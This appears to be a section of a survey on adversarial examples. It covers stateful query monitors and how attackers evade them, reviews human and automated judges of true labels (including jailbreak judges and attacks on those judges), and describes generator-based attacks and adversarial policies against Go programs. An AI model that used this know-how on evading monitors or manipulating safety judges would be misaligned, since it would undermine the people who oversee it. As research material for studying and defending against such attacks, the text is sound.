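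Nelson and colleagues assume that the classifier does not adapt during the attack and that the attacker does not need to hide. They acknowledge that many real attackers would need to hide, because repeated queries built around one forbidden message make the attacker's intentions easier to infer.

### Watching the sequence of queries

A defender can look for attackers who start with an image and refine it over thousands of slightly different queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed a monitor that does this by examining each user's recent history instead of judging images one by one.

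For each user, the monitor stores a compressed version of every recent image. The neural network that compresses the images is trained to give similar codes to a picture and to a rotated, shifted or brightened copy. When a new image arrives, the monitor calculates its average distance to the 50 most similar images in the user's history. If the average is below a threshold, the operator cancels the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images if someone submitted them in random order, and they concede that a real service may need a lower rate.

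Chen and colleagues ran two standard attacks against the system. Both always succeeded eventually, but one took an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 detections, and the other took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both attacks were detected about once every 51 queries, which is almost the fastest possible rate for a monitor that needs 50 earlier images to compare. The monitor in effect limits each account to about 50 similar queries. Whether that stops an attacker depends on the price of 288 accounts, so they assume that each account requires something like a credit card or a phone number.

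Chen and colleagues then tried to evade their own monitor with a method they call query blinding. Before sending an image, the attacker rotates it, shifts it or changes its brightness, so that successive queries look different but the attacker can still learn roughly what it wants from the answers. Some changes, such as added noise, made one of the attacks fail completely, while brightness changes made it work better. Even so, every version set off at least 100 detections on average. When the changes were large, the trained network caught six to eight times as many queries as a plain comparison of pixels. They concluded that an attacker could weaken the monitor but not defeat it completely.

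An attacker with enough accounts can still outlast this monitor, because it clears a user's history after each detection. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) addressed that problem by comparing each query with earlier ones from all users and rejecting any that match, so an attacker gains nothing by switching accounts.

Comparing whole images would be too slow, since Li and colleagues found that checking one photograph against a million others took 23 minutes on an ordinary server. Blacklight instead rounds the pixel values, puts them in a single row, and takes every run of, for example, 20 consecutive values. It converts each run into a number using a one-way hash function and a secret random value, then keeps the 50 highest-ranked numbers as the image's fingerprint. A small CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,053 such runs. Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of them, so on average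 it replaces fewer than one of the 50 numbers. If two fingerprints share more than a set number of entries, Blacklight treats both images as part of an attack.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on four image datasets against five attacks that usually need thousands of queries. It detected every attack, generally within two to six queries, though one method took up to about 40 to detect. When Blacklight rejected matching queries, no attack succeeded. Persistent attackers succeeded 78 to 100 per cent of the time against the monitor by Chen and colleagues, because it flagged fewer than 2 per cent of their queries, consistent with one detection in every 51.

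Blacklight empties its store every day or two to save space, so an attacker could send one version of an image, wait for the reset and send the next. At one query a day, an attack that needs 3,000 queries would take more than eight years. An attacker who needs very few queries is harder to stop. Li and colleagues simulated one who is assumed to know the exact gradient at every step, which makes the attack nearly as efficient as a white-box one. Blacklight detected all the attacks of one such type and 81 per cent of another.

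*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that at least one later attack, which uses only the model's top label, gets past Blacklight. Rotating images may also help attackers evade any system that matches pixels, since *AdvQDet* (2024) notes that such matching is sensitive to rotation. The 2026 paper also says that both monitors may mistake similar but innocent images, such as successive stills from a security camera, for an attack. It describes an alternative that flags accounts whose images often leave the classifier almost evenly split between two labels, but an attacker sending such images is probably already close to a successful one.

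### Why dissimilar queries escape

These monitors rely on the distance limit that unrestricted attackers ignore. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker must send similar images because the final one has to resemble the original. The ordinary photographs in a test set attack are unrelated, so Blacklight has no basis for rejecting them, and the attacker finds a mistake as quickly as without the monitor.

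Blacklight does stop the attacker from exploiting the same mistake again, because an exact copy of the input has the same fingerprint, as do many copies with tiny changes. It therefore works like Goodfellow's memorisation defence extended to near matches, and it also fails against a thief who needs only one success. The operator's only remaining defence against that thief is the plain query budget.

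### Forecasting from a small test

To set a query budget, the operator needs to know r, and a small r is hard to measure. If a classifier makes no mistakes on n independent test inputs, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that r is below about 3/n. After 10,000 such inputs, r could still be as high as 3 × 10^-4. An attacker with 100 tries would then have at most a 3 per cent chance of success, which may be acceptable, but one with 100,000 tries could be almost certain to succeed. To keep that second attacker's chance below 1 per cent, r must be no higher than about 10^-7, and showing this would take about 30 million tests without a mistake.

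In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a small number of queries what a much larger number would produce. A language model chooses its answers at random, so each input has its own chance of producing a given bad answer, and a tester with access to the model's probabilities can calculate that chance without waiting for the answer to appear. To take a simplified example, suppose that among 1,000 inputs, 100 have a chance above 10^-8, ten above 10^-7 and one above 10^-6. Each tenfold rise in the chance makes such inputs ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, a million inputs should include about one with a chance above 10^-3, although the tester has seen nothing close to that.

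Such a forecast depends on the pattern continuing beyond the data and on future inputs resembling the tested ones. The second condition may be reasonable for millions of ordinary users, but it does not hold for an attacker who chooses each input based on earlier answers. That attacker may reach the worst inputs far sooner than forecast.

### Attacks that need few queries or none

An attacker can also do most of the search for an adversarial image on a substitute model. Chen and colleagues point out that their monitor cannot, by definition, detect an attacker who makes an image that fools the substitute and submits it once. They suggest combining the monitor with training on adversarial images made for several other models. Li and colleagues recommend a similar combination and consider substitute attacks the weaker threat, with lower success rates than attacks that query the model directly.

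Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) report less encouraging results in *Beware the Black-Box*. They tested nine recent defences against attackers who trained substitutes, and seven improved security by less than 25 per cent over an undefended network. The nine did not include the training method that Chen and colleagues recommend, so the results do not directly contradict them. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker trains the substitute on the defended model's answers. Mahmood and colleagues let the attacker use between 1 and 100 per cent of the training images for this. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, 1 per cent is only 500 queries, all ordinary and mostly dissimilar photographs. Five accounts with 100 queries each could send them without setting off a monitor that looks for near-copies.

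If someone leaks or publishes the model, the attacker can test inputs offline and submit only those they already know will work. The operator can still charge for accounts and stop repeated use, but even a limit of one query per account no longer makes the search for those inputs expensive.

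## Who decides that the classifier is wrong

An attacker with a copy of the classifier can compute its answer f(x) for any image x, but has no copy of the oracle o, which defines the right answer. The impossibility argument depends on both f and o, because a mistake is an image on which they differ. A classifier could therefore make mistakes that its attacker cannot recognise.

Many attackers avoid this problem because their goal already fixes the true label. A thief knows that a phone should reject everything except its owner's face, so any picture the thief uses to unlock it has been misclassified. A spammer knows that their own advertisement is spam. The problem is harder for an attacker who generates thousands of images automatically and can't look at them all. It is also harder for researchers, who have to convince others that the classifier was wrong. They need a rule for deciding the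 true label, and their choice of rule changes which attacks are valid.

### Majorities and vetoes

Song and colleagues accepted the majority view of five crowd workers, while Brown and colleagues required a unanimous verdict from at least three judges. Suppose a certain share of people would call an image a bird, and both groups choose their judges at random.

| Share of people who see a bird | Chance that a majority of five says "bird" | Chance that three judges all say "bird" |
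|---|---|---|
| 99% | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 90% | 99% | 73% |
| 80% | 94% | 51% |
| 60% | 68% | 22% |

Both rules accept nearly all clear pictures. The majority rule also accepts about two-thirds of pictures that 40 per cent of people would dispute, so it gives the attacker more valid images, though a defender could fairly call some of them ambiguous.

The contest's rule is stricter than the table shows. Each judge answers "definitely" or "I'm not sure", and one unsure judge is enough to reject an image. To answer "definitely", a judge must also be confident that no other judge would guess the opposite. The judges must also be certain that the other class is absent, even as a toy or a drawing, so a photograph of a real bicycle with a stuffed bird in its basket is invalid. A photorealistic computer rendering of a bicycle is valid.

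Attackers can weaken a strict vote by resubmitting similar images. If 60 per cent of people see a bird in an image, and three new judges assess each copy, an attacker who submits ten near-copies has a 91 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted unanimously. Brown and colleagues expected attackers to upload a similar image after a rejection instead of appealing. Defenders can appeal if they find an accepted image ambiguous, and a review board then consults more judges or decides itself. Before a defence wins the prize, the board also checks every image the judges rejected, which could restore a valid attack.

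Song and colleagues hired workers who labelled ordinary MNIST digits almost perfectly. This shows that the workers were careful, but it doesn't show that they would agree about strange or distorted digits. Song and colleagues also chose tasks that workers would find easy: reading digits and sorting faces into female and male. They considered the small photographs of CIFAR-10 more ambiguous.

The choice of domain can matter as much as the voting rule. Dunn and colleagues asked people to pick the computer-generated digit out of ten images. A perfectly realistic digit would escape notice 90 per cent of the time, but theirs escaped only about half the time. Many of these digits would be doubtful attacks in Song and colleagues' domain, which is limited to realistic images, but Dunn and colleagues' wider domain includes any digit that people can read. A defender who accepts the wider domain has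 to classify every legible digit correctly, including those that nobody would plausibly have written.

### What a true label costs

An image generator gives every picture an intended label, but the picture may not match it. Dunn and colleagues found that training a generator to fool a classifier conflicted with training it to make realistic digits. When they trained a generator from scratch to do both, the changes that served one aim came to point in nearly the opposite direction to those that served the other. If fooling the classifier dominated, almost every image fooled it, but the images became noticeably unrealistic and their true labels could change. The team therefore started with a generator that already made realistic digits, and included the aim of fooling the classifier in only a random share of the training steps.

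An attacker can use the intended labels to decide which images are worth checking. The attacker runs f on each generated image and keeps those where its answer differs from the intended label. Some of these are mistakes by the classifier, and the rest are mistakes by the generator. If the classifier misreads a share r of the images and the generator draws the wrong thing in a share g, and the two rarely coincide, the average number of images that someone must check to find one real mistake is about

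1 + g/r

| Classifier's error rate r | Images to check per real mistake, if g = 1% |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 |
| 0.01% | 101 |
| 0.0001% | about 10,000 |

A better classifier therefore makes each mistake more expensive to confirm, but the cost is still modest. If three people judge each image at one cent per judgment, checking 10,000 images costs $300. An attacker who relies on their own judgment pays nothing.

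The defender can use the same shortcut to look for mistakes, but not to show that none remain. The classifier and the generator may both be wrong about an image, so the defender would need a true label for every image in O. Labelling all 69 billion black-and-white images of 6 by 6 pixels at three cents each would cost about $2 billion.

The cost of labelling also limits research. Dunn and colleagues attacked five networks with proven resistance to small changes, but to save money they asked people to check the images for only one.

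### When the true label changes and the answer does not

Research on small perturbations avoids most of this expense by assuming that a small change doesn't alter the true label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that this assumption can fail. In one of its examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. A classifier trained to ignore changes of that size wrongly labels the new image a 3.

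Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between distance and meaning. A measure of distance is aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, and the usual measures don't meet this condition. In one photograph, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple. By a standard measure, the new picture was exactly as far from the original as a copy with barely visible random noise.

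Finding an aligned measure would be as hard as solving the whole classification task. Someone who had one, along with a single labelled image from each class, could classify any new image by finding the nearest labelled image. By the definition of alignment, that labelled image would always belong to the correct class, so this method would agree with the oracle everywhere.

Without an aligned measure, no single limit ε is right. If ε is small, larger changes that leave the meaning intact may still fool the classifier. If ε is large, some changes within the limit alter the meaning, and a classifier that ignores every change up to ε will miss them.

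Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, allowing each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to change by at most 0.4. A program altered 100 digits by moving each one towards the closest digit of another class, after small rotations and shifts. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with ordinary digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a label different from the original. The program succeeded on 37 per cent of its digits, and the researcher on 88 per cent.

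They then tested a classifier on the same images. It had a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87 per cent of the MNIST test digits, no change within the limit of 0.4 could alter its correct answer. On the program's 100 images, the classifier still gave the original label 96 per cent of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63 per cent of the time. On the handmade images they matched 12 per cent of the time, about as often as random guesses would. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even on images that people now labelled differently.

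These images are in A_u, because people give them a definite label and the classifier gives a different one. They are not perturbation-based adversarial examples, because the definition of A_p requires the true label to stay the same. Hardening a classifier against small changes can therefore create unrestricted adversarial examples. On the program's images whose label had changed, an undefended network agreed with people 51 per cent of the time, while none of five hardened networks agreed with them more than 27 per cent of the time. Training on digits that had also been rotated and shifted reduced the problem, but models hardened against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

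A defence can also fail because the defender learns too late which changes are permissible. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) constructs a task that a small classifier can solve robustly only if the defender knows the permissible changes before training. In a simplified version, each input contains three encrypted copies of its label, each with its own key, and the keys are so large that the classifier can store only one. The attacker may replace one copy, and the measure of distance determines which one. A defender who knows the measure in advance can store the key to a protected copy, so the classifier always reads the right label. If the measure is chosen after training, the attacker can pick one that allows them to replace the only copy the classifier can read.

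A classifier large enough to hold all three keys could read every copy and take a majority vote, so the result limits only small classifiers. The task is also artificial, and its difficulty depends on cryptographic assumptions. But the result shows that a defender can fail because somebody settled the rules too late, even if the task is solvable under each possible set of rules.

### Images that people get wrong

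The human oracle also makes mistakes. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made images that fooled ten neural networks and showed them to 38 people. The researchers first put the images through a filter that imitates the blurring at the edges of human vision, so that the attack would rely on details people can see. Each image appeared for about 70 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and the viewer chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

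Of the 35 people who saw cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the attacked images than on clean ones. The changes might simply have made the images harder to see, so the researchers also tested a control in which they turned each pattern of changes upside down before adding it to its image. The upside-down patterns had almost no effect on the networks, and 22 of the 35 people were less accurate on the original attack than on the control. In another test, neither answer was correct. For example, viewers saw an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks, and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's label more often than chance would predict.

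Elsayed and colleagues knew that they had fooled viewers, and not changed the true class, because people generally saw the right object when given unlimited time. They point out that if a mistake were defined as any departure from human judgement, people could never be mistaken. To study attacks on people with unlimited time, researchers would need a source of true labels other than people looking at pictures.

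Even people who take their time may disagree with the supposed true label of an image made to attack a strong classifier. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that set a record by withstanding a standard attack on 73.71 per cent of 10,000 test images. The attack could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. They asked three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 to label the 2,629 images that had fooled the classifier.

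An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 28 per cent of the attack's apparent successes, were invalid. Some no longer showed a clear object. For 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else.

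Without the invalid images, the classifier's accuracy under attack rises from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that people would label about 90 per cent of all 10,000 attacked images correctly, assuming they made no errors on the images the classifier got right. A classifier that scored 100 per cent on this test would therefore have to give some images their original label even though people no longer see them that way, as the certified digit classifier does.

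Three people from one research team are a small panel, and their rule favours the attacker, because an image could count as valid even if half of the raters got it wrong. Under the unanimity rule of the bird-or-bicycle contest, many more of the 2,629 images would probably be invalid.

### Exact answers and disputed ones

Some tasks have an oracle that no panel can dispute. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a number is prime. An attacker seeking a number that a classifier misclassifies as prime can check each candidate by computer, with very little computation. The rules of a game such as Go determine who has won, and a tester can find out whether a program runs by running it. With an oracle like this, an attacker can automate the whole search and prove any mistake to a sceptic, and the defender can also automate testing.

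Some tasks are at the other extreme, where the true label is a matter of judgement. Much recent research concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. Rando and colleagues stress that "harmful" has no formal definition. They also note that, unlike in attacks on image classifiers, the right behaviour does not depend on the input, because a model should not produce harmful content whatever the prompt. The oracle therefore has to judge the response. Even the rule against harmful content needs exceptions, because a prompt that asks a model to repeat a harmful text reveals no meaningful weakness.

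A vague boundary does not by itself protect a model, because the attacker can ignore disputed cases and look for a response that everyone would call harmful, just as an attacker in the bird-or-bicycle contest can avoid blurred birds. Vagueness causes more trouble for a defender who wants to claim that no mistakes remain, and for researchers comparing how well two attacks work.

Early studies of jailbreaks searched each response for set phrases. Most studies now use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues call this circular because it gives the undefined task to a second model of the same kind. Many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. If a defence filters responses with a model similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score because both models miss the same harmful responses. People are not always better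 judges, because someone without expertise can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

### How often automated judges err

Published measurements of these judges differ widely. For *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 randomly sampled responses and agreed on 93.4 per cent of them. Three language models agreed with one or other expert 88.5 to 97.1 per cent of the time, so they did about as well as a second expert would.

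*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports far worse results. The researchers ran five attacks on four language models and used one automated judge to pick out responses that seemed harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these responses and found only 1,437 harmful, or 22 per cent, according to the paper's counts. The paper prints the percentages the other way round, apparently by mistake. On average, four other automated judges were only slightly better than chance at telling harmful responses from harmless ones.

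The two results can both be right, because the samples differ. A random sample consists mostly of easy cases, while a judge had already flagged every response used in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful and that a judge classifies 93 per cent of both the harmful and the harmless ones correctly. It flags about 47 harmful responses and 67 harmless ones, so more than half of the responses it flags are harmless, although its overall accuracy is 93 per cent. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) includes a small check on deliberately difficult cases. Its researchers agreed with an automated judge on 91 per cent of 80 decisions about whether a response was unsafe, but on only 79 per cent of 104 decisions about whether a model had refused a harmless request.

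An automated judge is usually also a fixed model, so a long enough search will find its mistakes. One of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* tries each request up to 10,000 times and keeps the response a judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, 10,000 harmless responses will produce about ten false alarms, and the attack will seem to have worked. The paper concludes that such attacks partly exploit the judge rather than the model under test.

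The study cannot show how much harmful content judges miss, because people labelled only the responses that the first judge had flagged. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that small judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, under-reported successful jailbreaks, in the worst case more than twentyfold. On one set of responses they found none, while larger judges and people found many. The small judges still passed the usual checks, because they gave consistent answers and most responses were refusals. If 95 per cent of responses are refusals, a judge that labels every response a refusal is 95 per cent accurate.

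The direction of the error depends on the judge. According to *MultiBreak* (2026), Llama Guard, a model built to detect unsafe content, marked many harmless answers as unsafe, while a GPT judge raised fewer false alarms but agreed poorly with people about the answers of some models. *PandaGuard* (2025) found only moderate agreement among judges based on different language models. Attackers can also target the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 ways of manipulating automated judges, several of which succeeded consistently across tasks and models. How well a judge resisted manipulation depended heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions.

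Errors like these make benchmark results harder to interpret. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models and found that the average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08 per cent without jailbreaks to 18.65 per cent with them. They also found that automated judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe, so both figures may be too high. Three of the eight models appeared safer under attack than without it, and Maple and colleagues list the judges' behaviour among the possible reasons.

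## Whether mistakes that exist can be found

The impossibility argument assumes that an attacker can search for long enough to find a mistake. The existence of a mistake does not guarantee this, even if the attacker would recognise one at once. A thief who must try a safe's combinations one at a time, for example, may never reach the right one. Experiments on trained networks mostly suggest that attackers can find mistakes, even very rare ones. The best reasons to think that a search could fail come from cryptography.

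### Searching inside an image generator

Song and colleagues searched for mistakes with an image generator, a network g that turns a class y and a list of random numbers z into a picture g(z, y). With y set to "3", different values of z give differently drawn 3s. Suppose the attacker wants a picture that people read as a 3 and the classifier f labels "5". The search goes as follows:

1. Draw a random starting list z⁰ and set z equal to it.
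2. Calculate how each number in z affects a quantity called the loss, and adjust them all slightly to reduce it. Repeat this 100 to 500 times.
3. If f now labels the picture "5", keep it. Otherwise, go back to the beginning with a new z⁰.

The loss has three terms:

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count. The first term is

L₀ = −log f("5" | g(z, "3"))

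where f("5" | …) is the classifier's confidence that the picture shows a 5. This term falls as f becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The next term keeps the search near its starting point:

L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)

Here m is the length of the list. If ε is 0.1, a number that moves from 0.50 to 0.55 costs nothing, while one that moves to 0.90 adds 0.3 to the sum. Without this term, every search might end at the same picture. The last term uses a second classifier, c, which learned to name classes while the generator was in training:

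L₂ = −log c("3" | g(z, "3"))

The loss term weighted by λ₂ rises if c stops classifying the picture as a 3. Song and colleagues hoped that c would not make the same mistakes as f, so that a picture c classified as a 3 would probably look like a 3 to people as well. But they set λ₂ to zero in all their attacks on MNIST's handwritten digits, so there they relied on the generator to produce the right class.

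The search targeted two MNIST classifiers that came with mathematical guarantees. These guaranteed that no attack changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could succeed on more than 35 per cent of images for one classifier and 5.8 per cent for the other. The search produced 1,000 pictures per digit for each classifier, and crowd workers confirmed the intended digit in 86.6 and 88.8 per cent of them, respectively. The guarantees were still correct, because they covered only small changes to existing images and these pictures were new. Workers confirmed more than 96 per cent of the intended 8s but only about half of the intended 1s.

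Every picture the workers saw had already fooled the classifier, because the search restarts until f makes an error. These percentages give the share of those pictures that the classifier really got wrong, as opposed to ones the generator drew badly. They do not show how many searches failed. An attacker with a private copy may not care about failed searches, which use only computing time. At these rates, an attacker who checks the pictures by eye needs to look at fewer than 1.2 on average to find a valid one.

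Song and colleagues also attacked three classifiers trained on adversarial images, this time aiming for a particular wrong label. In one version of the attack, they added a little adjustable noise to each generated image.

| Classifier's task | Success rate of a small-change attack | Misread pictures that people confirmed, no added noise | The same, with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
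| House numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| Female and male faces | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The small-change column counts successful attempts, with any wrong label counted as a success, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others. They still show that the training had given two of the three classifiers considerable resistance to small changes.

A perturbation attack can also beat a certified classifier if the attacker allows larger changes. When Song and colleagues raised the limit on the size of changes to 0.31 for one of the certified classifiers, the attack succeeded 86 per cent of the time. But when they paired each altered image with an ordinary one, people picked out the altered image 92.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for the generated pictures. Guessing would give 50 per cent. An attacker who must avoid suspicion would therefore prefer the generator,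 though people could often detect its pictures too.

Song and colleagues suggest that searching through z works because the classifier's score responds almost linearly to small changes in z. If z contains 100 numbers and each has about the same influence, moving every one by 0.1 in whichever direction helps has the same effect as moving a single number by 10. Each number stays close to its starting value, so the generator still produces a plausible 3, but the combined effect may be enough to change the label.

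### Mistakes that carry over to other models

The generator search needs a copy of the classifier, but the pictures it finds can also fool other classifiers. Song and colleagues took the pictures that had fooled one hardened digit classifier, kept those that people had confirmed, and tested five other networks on them. These networks misread between 4.9 and 22.9 per cent of the pictures without added noise, and between 15.1 and 37 per cent of those with it.

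The highest figure was for one of the certified classifiers, which misclassified only 1.8 per cent of ordinary test digits. An attacker who had never seen that classifier would need about 56 tries on average to find a mistake with ordinary digits, but fewer than three with pictures made to fool the other model. A strict limit on queries would therefore give much less protection than the ordinary error rate suggests.

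Some searches for mistakes need neither a copy of the model nor a substitute for it. The MNIST tests by Gilmer and colleagues used a hardened classifier from the same designers as the one in the transfer experiment. The background attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. It could change any pixel except those brighter than 0.7 and those within two steps of such a pixel, counting steps up, down and sideways. The attack with random lines did not use the model's parameters, design or training data. It took a median of six queries, as would be expected if each line had about an 11 per cent chance of causing an error. Despite many attempts, nobody had broken this defence under the small-change rules, although attacks did fool it on some digits, but an unskilled person could find other mistakes in minutes.

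### Errors too rare to meet by chance

Those mistakes were common, so the two-spheres experiment is a better test of whether an attacker can find rare ones. Gilmer and colleagues followed the gradient to find errors in a network that had made none on 20 million random points. They put its error rate below one in 10 million, and some of the same researchers later wrote of a rate below one in 100 million. The random points alone do not support either figure at 95 per cent confidence. They show only that the rate is below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even at that rate, an attacker who tried random points would need almost 7 million attempts on average to find an error.

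The errors were rare, but they were close to random points on the inner sphere. The nearest error that the search could find was 0.18 away from such a point on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors on a high-dimensional sphere must be close to most points, whatever the model. Whichever point is taken as the north pole, almost all of the sphere's surface lies near the equator. Errors are farthest from a typical point when they form a single cap around a pole. But in 500 dimensions, even a cap that covers a very small share of the surface reaches almost to the equator, where most points are.

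| Share of the inner sphere in the cap | Height of the cap's edge above the equator |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.25 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.30 |

The height is roughly the distance from a typical point to the nearest error. Between the first row and the last, the errors become a billion times rarer but only about three times more distant. An attacker can therefore start almost anywhere and need to move only a short distance to reach an error. The hard part is choosing the direction, because a random step in 500 dimensions hardly moves towards the pole, and the gradient helps the attacker choose it.

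When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment in lower dimensions, between 10 and 90, training eventually produced networks in which the same search, run 100 times for 1,000 steps each, found no errors. They note that errors might still exist. The geometry also does not transfer directly to pictures. For MNIST, they described a set that contained 1 per cent of all digits and was at an average distance of about 6.6 from a digit, while an ordinary network with a 0.7 per cent error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. A network could in principle make as many mistakes on digits and have them much further away, though no trained network had that set of errors.

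*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a different method can almost solve the spheres task from a modest number of examples, even under attack. The distances between points suggest why. In 500 dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart, while a random point on the outer sphere is about 1.64 from a point on the inner one. A program could therefore classify a new point by measuring its distances to many known inner points, and moving the point slightly would barely change the answer. Standard networks have great difficulty learning to be this robust, so the result suggests that part of the trouble lies in how people train classifiers rather than in the task. However, almost solving the task is a weaker claim than showing that A_u is empty.

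### Measuring an error rate without meeting an error

For the simpler network on the spheres, whose score is a weighted sum of squares, one can estimate the error rate without sampling any errors. The network is perfect only if all 500 coefficients lie between about 0.59 and 1. Suppose half are 0.5 and half are 1.1, so that all of them fall outside this range. A random point has about half its squared length along each group of axes, so the coefficients average out to about 0.8 and the network classifies the point correctly. It misclassifies a point on the inner sphere only if more than five-sixths of the point's squared length lies along the axes with coefficient 1.1, which has a probability of about 5 × 10^-34 for a random point. An attacker who reads the parameters can still find a misclassified point immediately by choosing one that lies on any of those axes.

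Gilmer and colleagues give a general formula for the inner sphere, which treats the weighted sum as normally distributed:

error rate ≈ 1 − Φ(−μ/σ), with μ = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and σ² = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)²

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. In the example, μ is −100 and σ is about 11.4, so the formula gives roughly 10^-18. That is fifteen orders of magnitude too high, because the normal approximation is poor for such extreme events. The paper's estimates for networks trained on a million points, 10^-11 in one place and 10^-20 in another, are therefore also rough. Any of these rates would be more than good enough for a defender who expects only random inputs, but they don't measure how hard it is to find an error by calculation.

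Ordinary training can leave errors of this kind when a network is too small for its task. In a version with 2,000 dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 neurons, so its output could depend on at most 1,000 independent directions. Its estimated error rates were 10^-21 on the inner sphere and 10^-9 on the outer one. An attacker can use the parameters to calculate a point on the outer sphere that lies entirely in directions that don't affect the output. The network gives that point the same score as an input of all zeros, and so misclassifies it as being on the inner sphere.

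### Go programs

The board game Go is another test of search, and nobody has to label anything because the rules determine who has won. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and they capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, a Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself and plays much better than the best people. Before each move, its neural network picks out promising moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses these to look ahead. How well it plays depends on how much it looks ahead, which is measured in "visits".

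If KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 99 per cent and then loses, it has made something close to a confident mistake. The comparison is inexact because KataGo is not a classifier, and the rules of Go determine who won but not which move lost the game.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. They knew it must have some, because nobody can compute perfect play in a game as complex as Go. They expected these to be hard to find, since KataGo's games against itself should have exposed the easy ones. As far as they know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses they eventually found, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019.

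The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters or calculate gradients, so they had less than white-box access. They trained an opposing program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would have lost every game and learned little, so they started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version or let KataGo look further ahead.

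Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without look-ahead, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while this could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

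Repeating the search against the repaired program revealed another weakness. The new adversary induced KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent, and this estimate often fell only one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than any person, the adversary won 97 per cent of games. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 72 per cent. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. Amateurs beat the adversary easily, so its wins did not come from general skill at Go.

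Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy unaided. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Once someone has found an attack by search, other attackers may need only a description of it.

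### Repairing the Go programs

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new version, and it won again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. They considered Go a favourable setting for defence, because the programs are far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and people can easily learn to avoid the trap.

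One of their defences alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. This tested whether the convolutional design caused the weakness.

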